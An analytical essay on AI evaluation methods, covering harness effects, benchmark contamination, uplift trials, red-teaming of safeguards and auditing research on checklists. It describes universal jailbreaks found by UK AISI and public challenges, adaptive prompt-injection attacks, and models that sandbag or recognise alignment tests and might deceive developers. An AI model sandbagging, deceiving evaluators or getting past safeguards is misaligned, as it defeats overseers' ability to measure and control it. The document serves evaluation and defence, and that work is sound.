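The harness and the token budget can change a score as much as the scoring rule can. In a UK AISI test on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI. Performance was still rising at the highest budget AISI tried, so the result is a lower bound on what the model can do. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million tokens would have reported a lower score and could not have told from that score that a larger budget would improve it.

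OpenAI gives a similar example from its own cyber ranges. GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant information when a long session exceeds the model's context window. Testing without compaction would have understated the model's capability.

These examples support giving each model the strongest setup available. An attacker would use the strongest setup, and a test of whether a model can cause serious harm should match the attacker's resources. But if model A then scores higher than model B, the reason may be that somebody spent an extra week on A's harness. For comparisons, OpenAI recommends fixing the tasks, scoring and budget, and using either one shared harness or a small set chosen in advance. It cites METR's time horizon as a good example of this approach.

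A shared harness isn't necessarily neutral, however. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but lost to it in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. UA.News reports that the choice of model generally mattered more than the choice of harness, but that the harness had a larger effect on more powerful models. These results are a reason for caution about OpenAI's suggestion that its own open-source Codex CLI could serve as the fixed harness for comparing coding agents. It would be safer to use several harnesses from different makers and report whether the ranking stays the same.

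Harness effects can be small, and evaluators can measure them. When METR moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect, it ran five models on both. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, but all the new estimates stayed within the old confidence intervals. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models on its chart, partly because some of the older ones were no longer available. Scores from a shared setup stay comparable only if evaluators rerun the old models whenever they change it.

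OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost per success alongside the success rate. If an attack works 5% of the time and each attempt costs $100, the success rate is low, but an attacker who can tell when the attack has worked would pay about $2,000 per success on average. That is cheap under some threat models. Evaluators still have to decide which budgets are realistic, since they will miss a danger if they test with too small a budget and exaggerate it if they test with too large a one.

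### Contaminated, broken and worn-out tests

A benchmark can become less reliable even if nobody changes it. Contamination occurs when the tasks or their answers appear in the model's training data, or when an agent can look them up during the test. This tends to inflate the score, which then partly reflects memory or searching. Broken tasks usually lower the score, since a missing file can make a task impossible and a wrong answer key can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. However, a carelessly built environment may also raise the score by exposing the answer.

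SWE-bench Verified, for some time a standard measure of coding ability, suffered from both problems. It consists of programming tasks from real open-source projects, and automated tests check whether a model's code changes work. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. Models had seen some of the tasks in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

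These two faults compound each other. If the tests accept only one version of a fix, a model that remembers the published fix will pass where a model that wrote an equally good one will fail. The effect is worst among the best models, which have solved nearly all the sound problems and differ mainly on the faulty ones. A gain of a few points among these models may show little more than better memory.

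Evaluators can guard against contamination by keeping tasks private, as METR does with about 85% of its suite, but outsiders then can't inspect those tasks for faults. Evaluators can also compare a model's results on public and private tasks, although a gap isn't proof of contamination. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons barely changed, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. It fell because the model's high scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, no longer counted, and METR thinks those scores were legitimate.

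Tests also stop distinguishing between the best models as models improve, because those models all score about the same. METR doubled the number of long tasks in its suite in January 2026, but in its February progress report it already called the enlarged suite nearly saturated (METR, 2026). Competition speeds this up. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of more than 40 experts, who warned that developers may tune their systems to well-known tests without improving the systems' performance in real use.

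Replacing a saturated test lets evaluators measure new models, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Evaluators therefore need to run several models on both tests. They also need to retire tests before the scores become meaningless, though there is no fixed rule for when to do so. If they wait too long, safety evaluations may miss a jump in a model's ability because a saturated test can't detect it.

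### What is claimed and what was tested

A clean, well-run benchmark can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford guide for policymakers, reduces the problem to three questions: what is being claimed, what was tested, and whether the two match.

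Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA as their main example. It is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which even experts with PhDs score only 65%. They consider three claims that someone might base on a high score. The narrowest is that the model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences, and GPQA mostly supports it. A broader claim, that the model can answer specialised questions across scientific fields, would need evidence from other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and from questions without answer choices. The broadest claim is that the model has general graduate-level reasoning. GPQA provides little support for this because it doesn't cover enough kinds of reasoning, and nobody has shown that GPQA scores predict performance on reasoning tasks outside science.

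The same questions apply to METR's time horizon, which people often cite as evidence of how soon AI could take over professional work or AI research. METR tested self-contained tasks, mostly in software, that a program can mark. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that such tasks involve no coordination with other agents, seldom require careful use of limited resources and rarely penalize mistakes. Witkin also argues that the sample of human testers was small and biased, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing about large-scale automation from the measure.

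METR concedes much of the factual case. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. But "almost nothing" goes too far, because the benchmark can now be compared with some evidence from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The benchmark had also shown rapid improvement.

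Benchmark horizons seem to have been much less accurate about the level of AI capability. In June, METR's standing rule gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, but in October OpenAI's agents still had a success rate just short of 50% on two-to-four-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data of this kind from OpenAI and Google prove that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

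Part of the gap may come from how the hours are measured. METR counts the time a newcomer to the task would need, while OpenAI's staff presumably know their own systems, so a job that takes them three hours could take a contractor a day or more. OpenAI's hours are also estimates. But differences in measuring hours can't explain why agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A single time horizon doesn't describe such uneven abilities well.

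The mismatch arises partly because evaluators build tests around what software can mark. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate marking can push evaluators towards testing abilities that are easy to score. It wants them to treat that decision as a separate step in designing a test.

METR has started to use a wider range of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports new results that include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks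 are closer to the judgement that research requires, but their results are harder to reproduce because the marks depend on human opinion.

### Human uplift trials

Most benchmarks measure what a model does on its own. For many kinds of misuse, it matters more whether a person can do something harmful with the model that they couldn't do without it. A model might score well on biology questions but add little to what a determined user could find online. Another might score modestly but be very good at spotting a beginner's mistakes.

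Human uplift trials directly measure how much access to a model helps people with a task, usually as randomised controlled trials. Researchers randomly assign participants to do the same task either with the model or with, for example, only an internet search. They mark both groups' work in the same way, and the difference in average results is the estimated uplift. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ only by chance in skill and motivation. Red-teaming also involves people using a model, but it usually has no control group, so it can't show what the testers would have managed without the model.

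Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, of which six dealt mainly with biology and seven aimed at least partly to assess worst-case misuse. All but one were randomised trials with at least two groups. The number of participants ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

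That median is small for measuring uplift. If 55 people work with the model and 55 without it, and 45% of the first group succeed against 30% of the second, the standard error of the difference is √(0.45 × 0.55/55 + 0.3 × 0.7/55), or about 9 points. The 95% interval then runs from about −3 to +33 points, so a trial of this size could easily miss an effect that would worry a government. "No significant uplift" in a report may mean only that the trial was too small, and readers need the upper end of the interval to judge how large the effect could still be.

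Paskov and colleagues also found difficulties that larger samples won't solve. A company may update the model during the trial, so that early and late participants use different products. People in the control group may use AI anyway, because it is now built into everyday tools. Volunteers may differ from the attackers in the threat model. People also get better at using AI over time, so a result from last year's users may understate the effect for this year's. Even with random assignment, evaluators still have to judge how well the task and participants represent the real harm and the real attackers.

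A trial with 110 people is also hard to fit into a pre-release evaluation that lasts a week or two. Its results will often describe a model the developer has already replaced. Three of the 16 studies aren't expected to be published, for security or commercial reasons. Uplift trials are probably best kept for the few threats where the difference between knowledge and practical help would change a decision, and for occasionally checking whether cheaper benchmarks predict that help.

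Such trials still take place under artificial conditions. Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that tests should also follow how people adapt, work around or abandon AI systems in ordinary use. They are promoting their own programme for doing this, but the gap they describe is real. Evaluators cannot ethically watch real misuse happen, though, so a trial with a harmless stand-in task may be as close as they can get.

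### Where benchmarks do better than experts

Benchmarks track change better than expert impressions do. METR compared the two in its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on the benchmark index Anthropic uses was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

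The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so METR thought it might overstate the real improvement. It also couldn't show why progress had sped up, so METR relied on internal data and interviews, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public can't check that judgement.

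Long-running benchmarks can also show changes across the industry. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It could use only benchmarks that span many generations of models, and it cautions that progress may have accelerated less on tasks where correctness is harder to verify. A panel of experts could not have supplied a comparable series, because their standards would have shifted as the models improved.

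Comparisons between models are easier to defend with a benchmark than with red-teaming, because the test stays the same for every model. A red team that has spent two weeks on one model starts on the next with better techniques, so it may find more flaws in the second model even if that model is safer.

Benchmarks can also help evaluators decide where experts should spend their time. Building a good suite is expensive, but running it on another model costs far less than assembling specialists for each release. METR used its time horizon this way for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or rogue replication. The new model's horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and METR found no important changes in how OpenAI had built or trained it, so METR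 classed the model as a low-risk step.

Screening works best when the test covers something an attacker or a rogue agent would need. If a model fails at a necessary part of a harmful task despite strong elicitation, it probably can't do the whole task, whereas a pass shows only that it can do that part. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, provided the evaluator used a good harness and enough budget and the model didn't underperform on purpose, as some may when they recognise a test. A high score, or a sudden departure from the trend, is a reason to bring in people who can look for what the benchmark left out.

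## Expert red-teaming and what its findings can establish

Evaluators usually turn to red-teaming to find what a benchmark left out. It resembles penetration testing, in which companies hire specialists to break into their own computer systems. According to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute's experts may check whether a model helps with the set steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or they may start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and explore how far the model can get toward it. Experts also attack the safeguards around a model. In 2026, UK AISI got through the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of work.

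### From the rules of engagement to the retest

A red-teaming exercise begins with rules of engagement, which specify which version the testers may attack, what counts as success, what the testers can see and who is told about a finding first. When Anthropic opened a bounty programme for a safeguard system it had not yet released, it gave participants early access and offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, an input that gets past a model's safeguards across many different forbidden requests. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied a list of malicious cyber requests, and UK AISI looked for a way to make the model answer them.

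The rules can give testers advantages that a real attacker lacks. UK AISI began an earlier project on OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the testers unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so the testers could keep working.

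The threat model determines which failures matter. OpenAI was most concerned that GPT-5.5 would help attackers search for software vulnerabilities at scale and link several of them into a working attack. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, and added a fast classifier that picks out conversations about cybersecurity and a reasoning model that blocks the riskiest answers. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first write down what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind and what they assume. Without such a statement, a developer can dismiss an awkward finding as something the safeguards were never meant to stop.

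The choice of experts also depends on the threat. UK AISI's biological team combined people who knew how to attack AI systems with people who knew biosecurity. To test ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, the US institute CAISI brought together specialists in cybersecurity and AI agent security. A company can also invite a large group of testers, which brings in more ideas but makes confidential details harder to share.

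During exploration, the testers try something and use the response to decide what to try next. In the biological project, UK AISI and OpenAI met roughly once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. UK AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. OpenAI sometimes built a special configuration so that the testers could follow up on an earlier result.

Someone then has to confirm that an apparent success is real. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public challenge in which participants tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Software marked the answers, and four participants passed all eight questions. Anthropic's staff judged that only one of the four had a universal jailbreak. They judged another case to be borderline, partly because the participant had fed the model parts of the answer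 to the last question. The marking software also had faults, and failed to grade about 1% of submissions.

Rating severity means judging how much harm a flaw could cause, how reliably it works and how much skill an attacker would need. CAISI at first underestimated two new vulnerabilities it found in ChatGPT Agent because it thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it built an attack that worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed both vulnerabilities within one business day.

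The last steps are repair and retest. UK AISI's biological work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining some classifiers. A retest can repeat the known attack to see whether the repair blocks it, or it can search for new ways around the repair. The search takes far more work, but it tests the much stronger claim that the repair also blocks other attacks.

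### What the GPT-5.5 test established

UK AISI's universal jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI provided, including in long sessions where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards, but the version it gave UK AISI to test had a configuration problem, so UK AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked.

One confirmed failure refutes the claim that a set of safeguards stops expert attackers, however many other attempts it blocked. OpenAI also ran fixed tests of GPT-5.5's refusal training, and the model complied with policy in 97.5% of synthetic cases and 92.8% of cases drawn from real use. These figures don't contradict UK AISI's result, because they measure average behaviour on a set of difficult prompts, without the monitors, while an attacker needs only one method that works.

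The failure refutes a claim about the version UK AISI attacked. It doesn't show that the released version had the same weakness, because OpenAI changed the safeguards before release. It also doesn't show that criminals would have found the jailbreak, since few of them have UK AISI's skills and OpenAI might have banned their accounts first.

Part of OpenAI's evidence for the final configuration came from other external red-teaming campaigns. OpenAI reported that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from those campaigns, which is good evidence that it fixed the vulnerabilities it knew about. But recorded jailbreaks are a fixed test set, and blocking them is only weak evidence that the launch version would resist new ones. Only a fresh search on that version could have tested this, and UK AISI couldn't do one because of the configuration problem.

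### When a search finds nothing

Suppose UK AISI had been able to test the final version and had found nothing. The simplest analysis assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success, p. The chance that all n attempts fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. When n is large, the bound is about 3/n because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. As with benchmark runs, 300 attempts with no successes give an upper bound of about 1%.

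An attack that succeeds 1% of the time can still be dangerous, because an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound is also far too low if one expert makes all the attempts. Suppose the 300 attempts are variations on ten ideas, and variations on the same idea succeed or fail together. The expert has in effect made ten attempts, and the upper bound is about 26%. If all 300 are variations on a single idea, the bound is 95%. More attempts by the same expert can't fully solve this problem, because the expert won't try methods they don't know.

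Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, show that failing to find a jailbreak may prove little. In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic then changed the system, because the prototype refused too many harmless requests and took too much compute to run, and put an updated version online for a week in February 2025. It withstood attacks for five days, but by the end of the test one of 339 participants had found a universal jailbreak.

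If each participant counts as one independent attempt, the first test gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on the success rate per person, and the second gives a rate of about 0.3%. These results are compatible, because even if the prototype had been as easy to break as the later version, there was about a 58% chance that 183 people would find nothing. The comparison is rough, since the questions and conditions also differed. But Anthropic could not tell from the null result whether the prototype was unusually strong or the participants were unlucky.

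*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that no empirical test can prove a defence robust. It says evaluators should try as hard as they can to break the defence, and that the best possible outcome is that they fail. If skilled evaluators with enough time find no attack, easy attacks are unlikely to exist. The same result is much weaker evidence if nobody knows how hard they tried.

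### What a second team adds

A second team brings different ideas, and comparing its findings with the first team's gives a rough estimate of how much both have missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations by marking one catch, releasing it and checking what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, with 4 in common. Together they have found 18. The second team found 4 of the first team's 12 flaws, or one third. If it also found one third of all the flaws, its 10 findings suggest a total of about 30 (12 × 10 / 4), so about 12 are still undiscovered.

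This estimate assumes that the system stays the same while both teams work, that the teams don't share information, and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Someone must also be able to tell when two reports describe the same flaw. In practice, some flaws are easier for everyone to find, so both teams tend to find them, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Teams with different specialities can make it too high. A biologist and a software expert, for example, may have few findings in common simply because they looked in different places.

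The numbers in a typical exercise are also small, so a single finding can change the estimate considerably. With five findings in common it would fall to 24, and with three it would rise to 40. The method doesn't measure how serious the missing flaws are, and it suits faults in a product's configuration better than jailbreaks, which people can keep rewording. But a small overlap is a sign that the search is probably far from complete, and an evaluator needs more than one team to see it.

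### How results vary with skill, time and access

Nasr and colleagues compared fixed attacks, automated search and human experts by testing them on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an outsider hides in material the model reads). The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, and were often measured with fixed collections of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one defence, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with adapted ones.

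More than 500 people took part in an online competition with prizes. Participants and an automated search attacked the same 29 scenarios, each combining a model, a defence and a task. The fixed attack succeeded in none of these scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and at least one participant succeeded in every scenario.

Individual participants did less well than the crowd. Only three attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75% and beat the software, but an evaluator who hired either of the other two would have done better with the software. The comparison also favoured the crowd, because many people could attempt each scenario while the software had one run. Most of the defences came from research papers, and the automated search dates from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current products or attack tools.

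The time needed to find a jailbreak varies just as widely. UK AISI reports that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that the time required for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. The time also depends on the type of misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a UK AISI researcher says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A claim that a model's safeguards held for hours may therefore apply only to the narrow area where the developer put most of its effort.

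The time one team takes to break a safeguard is also weak evidence of how long similar teams would usually need. If an expert team has the same chance of success in every hour of work and breaks a safeguard after six hours, the average time for similar teams could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 237 hours (95% confidence interval). UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5 therefore established that experts could break that version, but not that they would usually need six hours.

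Greater access helps testers find flaws but makes it harder to judge the danger to the public. In the 2025 biological project, UK AISI found some failures that would have been much harder to find without its special access. Late in the project, developing a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. UK AISI thought that monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker, and that OpenAI would eventually have banned the account. A report on such a test needs to give the number of flags as well as the hours testers spent, because readers may otherwise assume that anyone could work that long without being interrupted.

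### The case for judgement

These results strongly support letting experts choose their own methods. Developers can train a model against any published set of attacks, and attackers will then use something else. Letting experts choose also helps them find faults that nobody has thought to test for. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's complete product in 2025, it found configuration faults that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. A benchmark of the model's answers would have missed them. Outsiders may also notice what a developer left out of scope. For example, METR reported in October 2026 that some of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was not eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

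In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposes giving judgement a larger role by having evaluators assess how well a developer understands its own model. The developer could use any method to gain that understanding, but would have to demonstrate enough of it to catch problems such as deception. Hubinger accepts that behavioural tests can measure what a model can do, but doubts that they can show whether its aims are safe, because a model that wanted to deceive its developers could behave well whenever it suspected a test. More red-teaming wouldn't necessarily help, because it also relies on behaviour that the model can control.

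Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to score below 50% on one test, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. The model scored 99.6%, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised that it was in an alignment test. The score alone can't show whether the model would have been equally honest if it had believed the situation was real.

Hubinger's proposal is persuasive as a criticism of behavioural tests but hard to put into practice. There is no accepted measure of how well a developer understands a model, and an evaluator could mistake a fluent explanation for a correct one. The evaluator could ask the developer to predict how the model will behave in new situations, then test those predictions. This would catch some bad explanations, but it is another behavioural test, so a model that recognised it as a test could still mislead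 both the developer and the evaluator. For now, the proposal is more useful for questioning a developer's reassuring conclusions than for deciding that a model is safe.

Informal judgement also has limits. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi was not confident that the tests in OpenAI's system card would pick up new alignment problems or dangerous capabilities, and relied instead on an overall impression, including people's reactions to the model. That may be reasonable for a commentator, but an evaluator whose conclusion affects a release needs to give reasons that another expert can examine.

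### Cost, reproducibility and "security theatre"

Red-teaming takes a lot of skilled labour. UK AISI says it usually covers fewer areas than automated testing, and that testers usually try each scenario only once. In 2024, UK AISI planned to start with automated tests that take a few days and bring in full expert teams, sometimes for several weeks, only when earlier results were worrying. This saves money, but the experts may never look at a model if the automated tests miss the danger. UK AISI treats the reliability of those tests as an open question.

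Crowds and software can reduce the hourly cost of red-teaming. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes for its public challenge and got about 3,700 hours of attacks, or roughly $15 an hour before the cost of running it. Most participants earned nothing, so this is a poor guide to the price of specialists. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used human experts and more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search to look for universal jailbreaks. Automated search can also continue after release, when a short contract with an outside team has ended.

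Another objection is that red-teaming is hard to reproduce. Two teams may find different flaws in the same model, as research on expert inconsistency suggests. This is a bigger problem for null results than for confirmed failures. Once a team has recorded a jailbreak, others with the same version of the model can try it, even if they would never have found it themselves. OpenAI says it now reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and retests. Nobody can reproduce a null result in the same way, because another team would search differently.

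Selective reporting is a more serious weakness. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders working from public information usually can't tell whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. In its account of the biological safeguard tests for GPT-5.5, OpenAI says that sustained expert attacks could make the model itself fail, but the final set of safeguards blocked the verified high-severity jailbreaks. The account doesn't give the number of testers, hours spent or jailbreaks found. OpenAI was more open about its cyber safeguards, publishing both UK AISI's successful attack and the failure to verify the repair.

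Better reporting would reduce this problem. OpenAI has recommended that reports on safeguard tests describe the configuration tested, the methods used to attack it and the budget or effort allowed. It also recommends that the test be as strong as the attacks the safeguards are claimed to withstand. The developer and the evaluator could also announce each exercise before it starts, so that outsiders could notice if the results never appeared. They would still have to keep some details of successful attacks private.

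The harshest criticism of red-teaming is that it can be "security theatre", which reassures people without making them safer. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) found that organisations used the term "red-teaming" for very different activities, and warned that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to security theatre.

The charge doesn't fit these repairs. CAISI's findings led OpenAI to fix two vulnerabilities within a day, and NIST (2025), CAISI's parent body, also credits this work with concrete security improvements. The charge is fairer when a company treats having been red-teamed as evidence that its model is safe. In the GPT-5.5 case, UK AISI's work exposed a serious weakness and prompted changes, but it gave the public no assurance that those changes were sufficient.

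UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposes a way to tie red-teaming more closely to release decisions. The developer would use red-teaming to estimate how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. It would then combine this estimate with capability tests and a threat model to calculate the remaining risk, and compare the result with a threshold. After release, it would update the calculation as people find new jailbreaks.

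The calculation needs good estimates of effort, which a single team can't provide. If five independent teams took an average of six hours, the range of 1.6 to 237 hours calculated above for one team would narrow to about 3 to 18 hours. That is still wide, but a developer could use it to rule out a claim that experts would typically need several days of work.

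## What experiments show about checklists and expert judgement

Hardly anyone has compared AI evaluators who follow a fixed procedure with those who rely on their own judgement. Researchers have made that comparison in other professions for decades, and written rules often matched or beat experienced professionals. But in fraud detection, which resembles AI evaluation in some important ways, standard checklists sometimes made professionals worse at detecting fraud.

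### Auditors with a list of warning signs

Fraud is rare and usually hidden. Auditors look for warning signs, or "red flags", such as a dishonest manager, and many firms have turned these into questionnaires. Karen Pincus tested one in *The Efficacy of a Red Flags Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud* (1989). Auditors who used it considered a fuller and more uniform set of signs than those who didn't. But when the case involved a real fraud, the auditors without the questionnaire did better.

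Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a fraud case from the enforcement files of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Some auditors had a standard checklist of risk factors and others had none. Some had a standard audit programme (a ready-made plan of tests) and others designed their own. Auditors with the checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without it. Auditors with the standard programme planned less effective tests than those who designed their own, judged against a model answer that a panel of experts had validated, and were no more willing to consult a fraud specialist.

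A lower rating was a mistake here only because the company was fraudulent. In an honest company, the same tendency might have saved the auditors unnecessary work. The groups were also small. Still, Pincus's result is in the same direction.

A list could have this effect because it gives every item similar prominence. Suppose a questionnaire has 40 questions and only three answers are worrying: sales are rising but cash isn't, the finance director has just resigned, and the chief executive's bonus depends on the share price. An auditor who considers these three together may see a motive, a method and someone who didn't want to sign the accounts, while one who works down the list sees 37 reassuring answers and three bad ones. Psychologists call this dilution, because irrelevant information weakens the effect of relevant information. People who use the same list are also likely to overlook the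 same things, so they agree more and can all make the same mistake.

Completing a form may also make people less critical. *Disclosure Checklists and Auditors’ Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (2017) proposes that this happens even when the checklist contains nothing relevant to the judgement, and that the effect favours the client most when the client's management appoints the auditor. If so, it should worry AI evaluators who depend on a developer for access.

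Telling auditors that something is wrong doesn't necessarily lead to better tests. Emory Business' *How do audit seniors respond to fraud risk* (2012) describes an experiment in which some auditors learned of a material weakness, a serious fault in a company's financial controls. They changed more of the audit plan than the others did, but mostly by taking larger samples throughout, which cost more and was no better at uncovering fraud. Few targeted the specific risk. An AI evaluator who reacts to a worrying result by running the same benchmark 10 more times would make a similar mistake.

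Some kinds of guidance did help. In *Improving Experienced Auditors’ Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, experienced auditors judged chief executives' statements in conference calls. They were less accurate about fraudulent companies than honest ones, unless the researchers first told them that negative emotion is a sign of deception. In *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, auditors identified more of the relevant risks when a prompt made them link the red flags to what management was trying to achieve. Both prompts are much shorter than a standard questionnaire, and the second asks auditors to think about an opponent.

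Boritz and Timoshenko (2014) argue in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing* that the earlier results are not a case against checklists in general. The studies mostly tested generic lists, which auditors applied alone before combining the answers in their heads. Boritz and Timoshenko propose tailoring the list to the client and combining the answers with a formal model. Unaided judgement is also a weak standard of comparison. Chui (2010) reviews earlier research in *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of Fraud Specialist and Audit Mindsets* and reports that auditors are generally poor at assessing fraud risk.

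### Combining the evidence with a formula

The idea of a formal model belongs to an older dispute in psychology over two methods of prediction, which Paul Meehl set out in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Both methods start with the same data about a person, such as test results and life history. In the clinical method, someone thinks the data over, sometimes with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion (Grove and Meehl, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996). In the mechanical method, someone puts the data through a fixed procedure, such as an equation.

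Grove and colleagues' 2000 meta-analysis covered 136 studies comparing the mechanical method with clinicians' judgement on many kinds of prediction. In a later preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of those studies favoured the clinicians.

The other 95% includes many ties. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) reports that algorithms were more accurate than experts in about half of several hundred such comparisons and roughly tied in most of the rest. It counts the ties as wins for the algorithm because the algorithm is cheaper. This is reasonable for loan applications, but less so where a formula would replace the one person likely to notice something new.

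Formulas can predict well without being fitted to data on past outcomes. Kahneman and colleagues describe a "reasoned rule", whose designer picks six to eight variables clearly related to the outcome, decides whether each should raise or lower the prediction, and weights them equally. A rule for predicting loan defaults would count assets in the applicant's favour and debts against. In many settings such rules predict about as well as statistical models fitted to real outcomes. An AI evaluator therefore can't reject a formula just because there has been no AI catastrophe to provide data, but can reasonably object that nobody has established which six to eight facts about a model predict catastrophe.

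These experiments also give both methods the same data, so they show which is better at combining evidence. They don't test the search for new evidence, which is much of an evaluator's work and a red team's main job.

A formula can also miss a decisive fact. In Meehl's famous example, a formula predicts whether someone will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. However, experts tend to find such exceptions too often, and they lose accuracy each time they overrule the formula for a weak reason.

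### Noise between experts

Experts do badly in these contests partly because they are inconsistent. This inconsistency, called noise, is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, whether by different people or by one person on different days. Marketplace's *When noise influences decision making* (2021) describes a study in which US asylum cases went to judges at random. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%.

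In the best-known example, underwriters at an insurance company priced the same policies independently. The median difference between them was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, while 828 senior executives from various industries had typically expected about 10% in judgements of this kind. The percentage is the gap between two prices divided by their average. In an example from Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem With 'Noise'*, one underwriter asks $9,500 and another $16,700, so the gap of $7,200 is 55% of the $13,100 average.

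Experience didn't seem to help much. Kahneman and colleagues ran similar tests at two financial firms, with about 70 professionals at one and 50 at the other, and found average differences of 48% and 60%. Among people with at least five years in the job, the figures were 46% and 62%.

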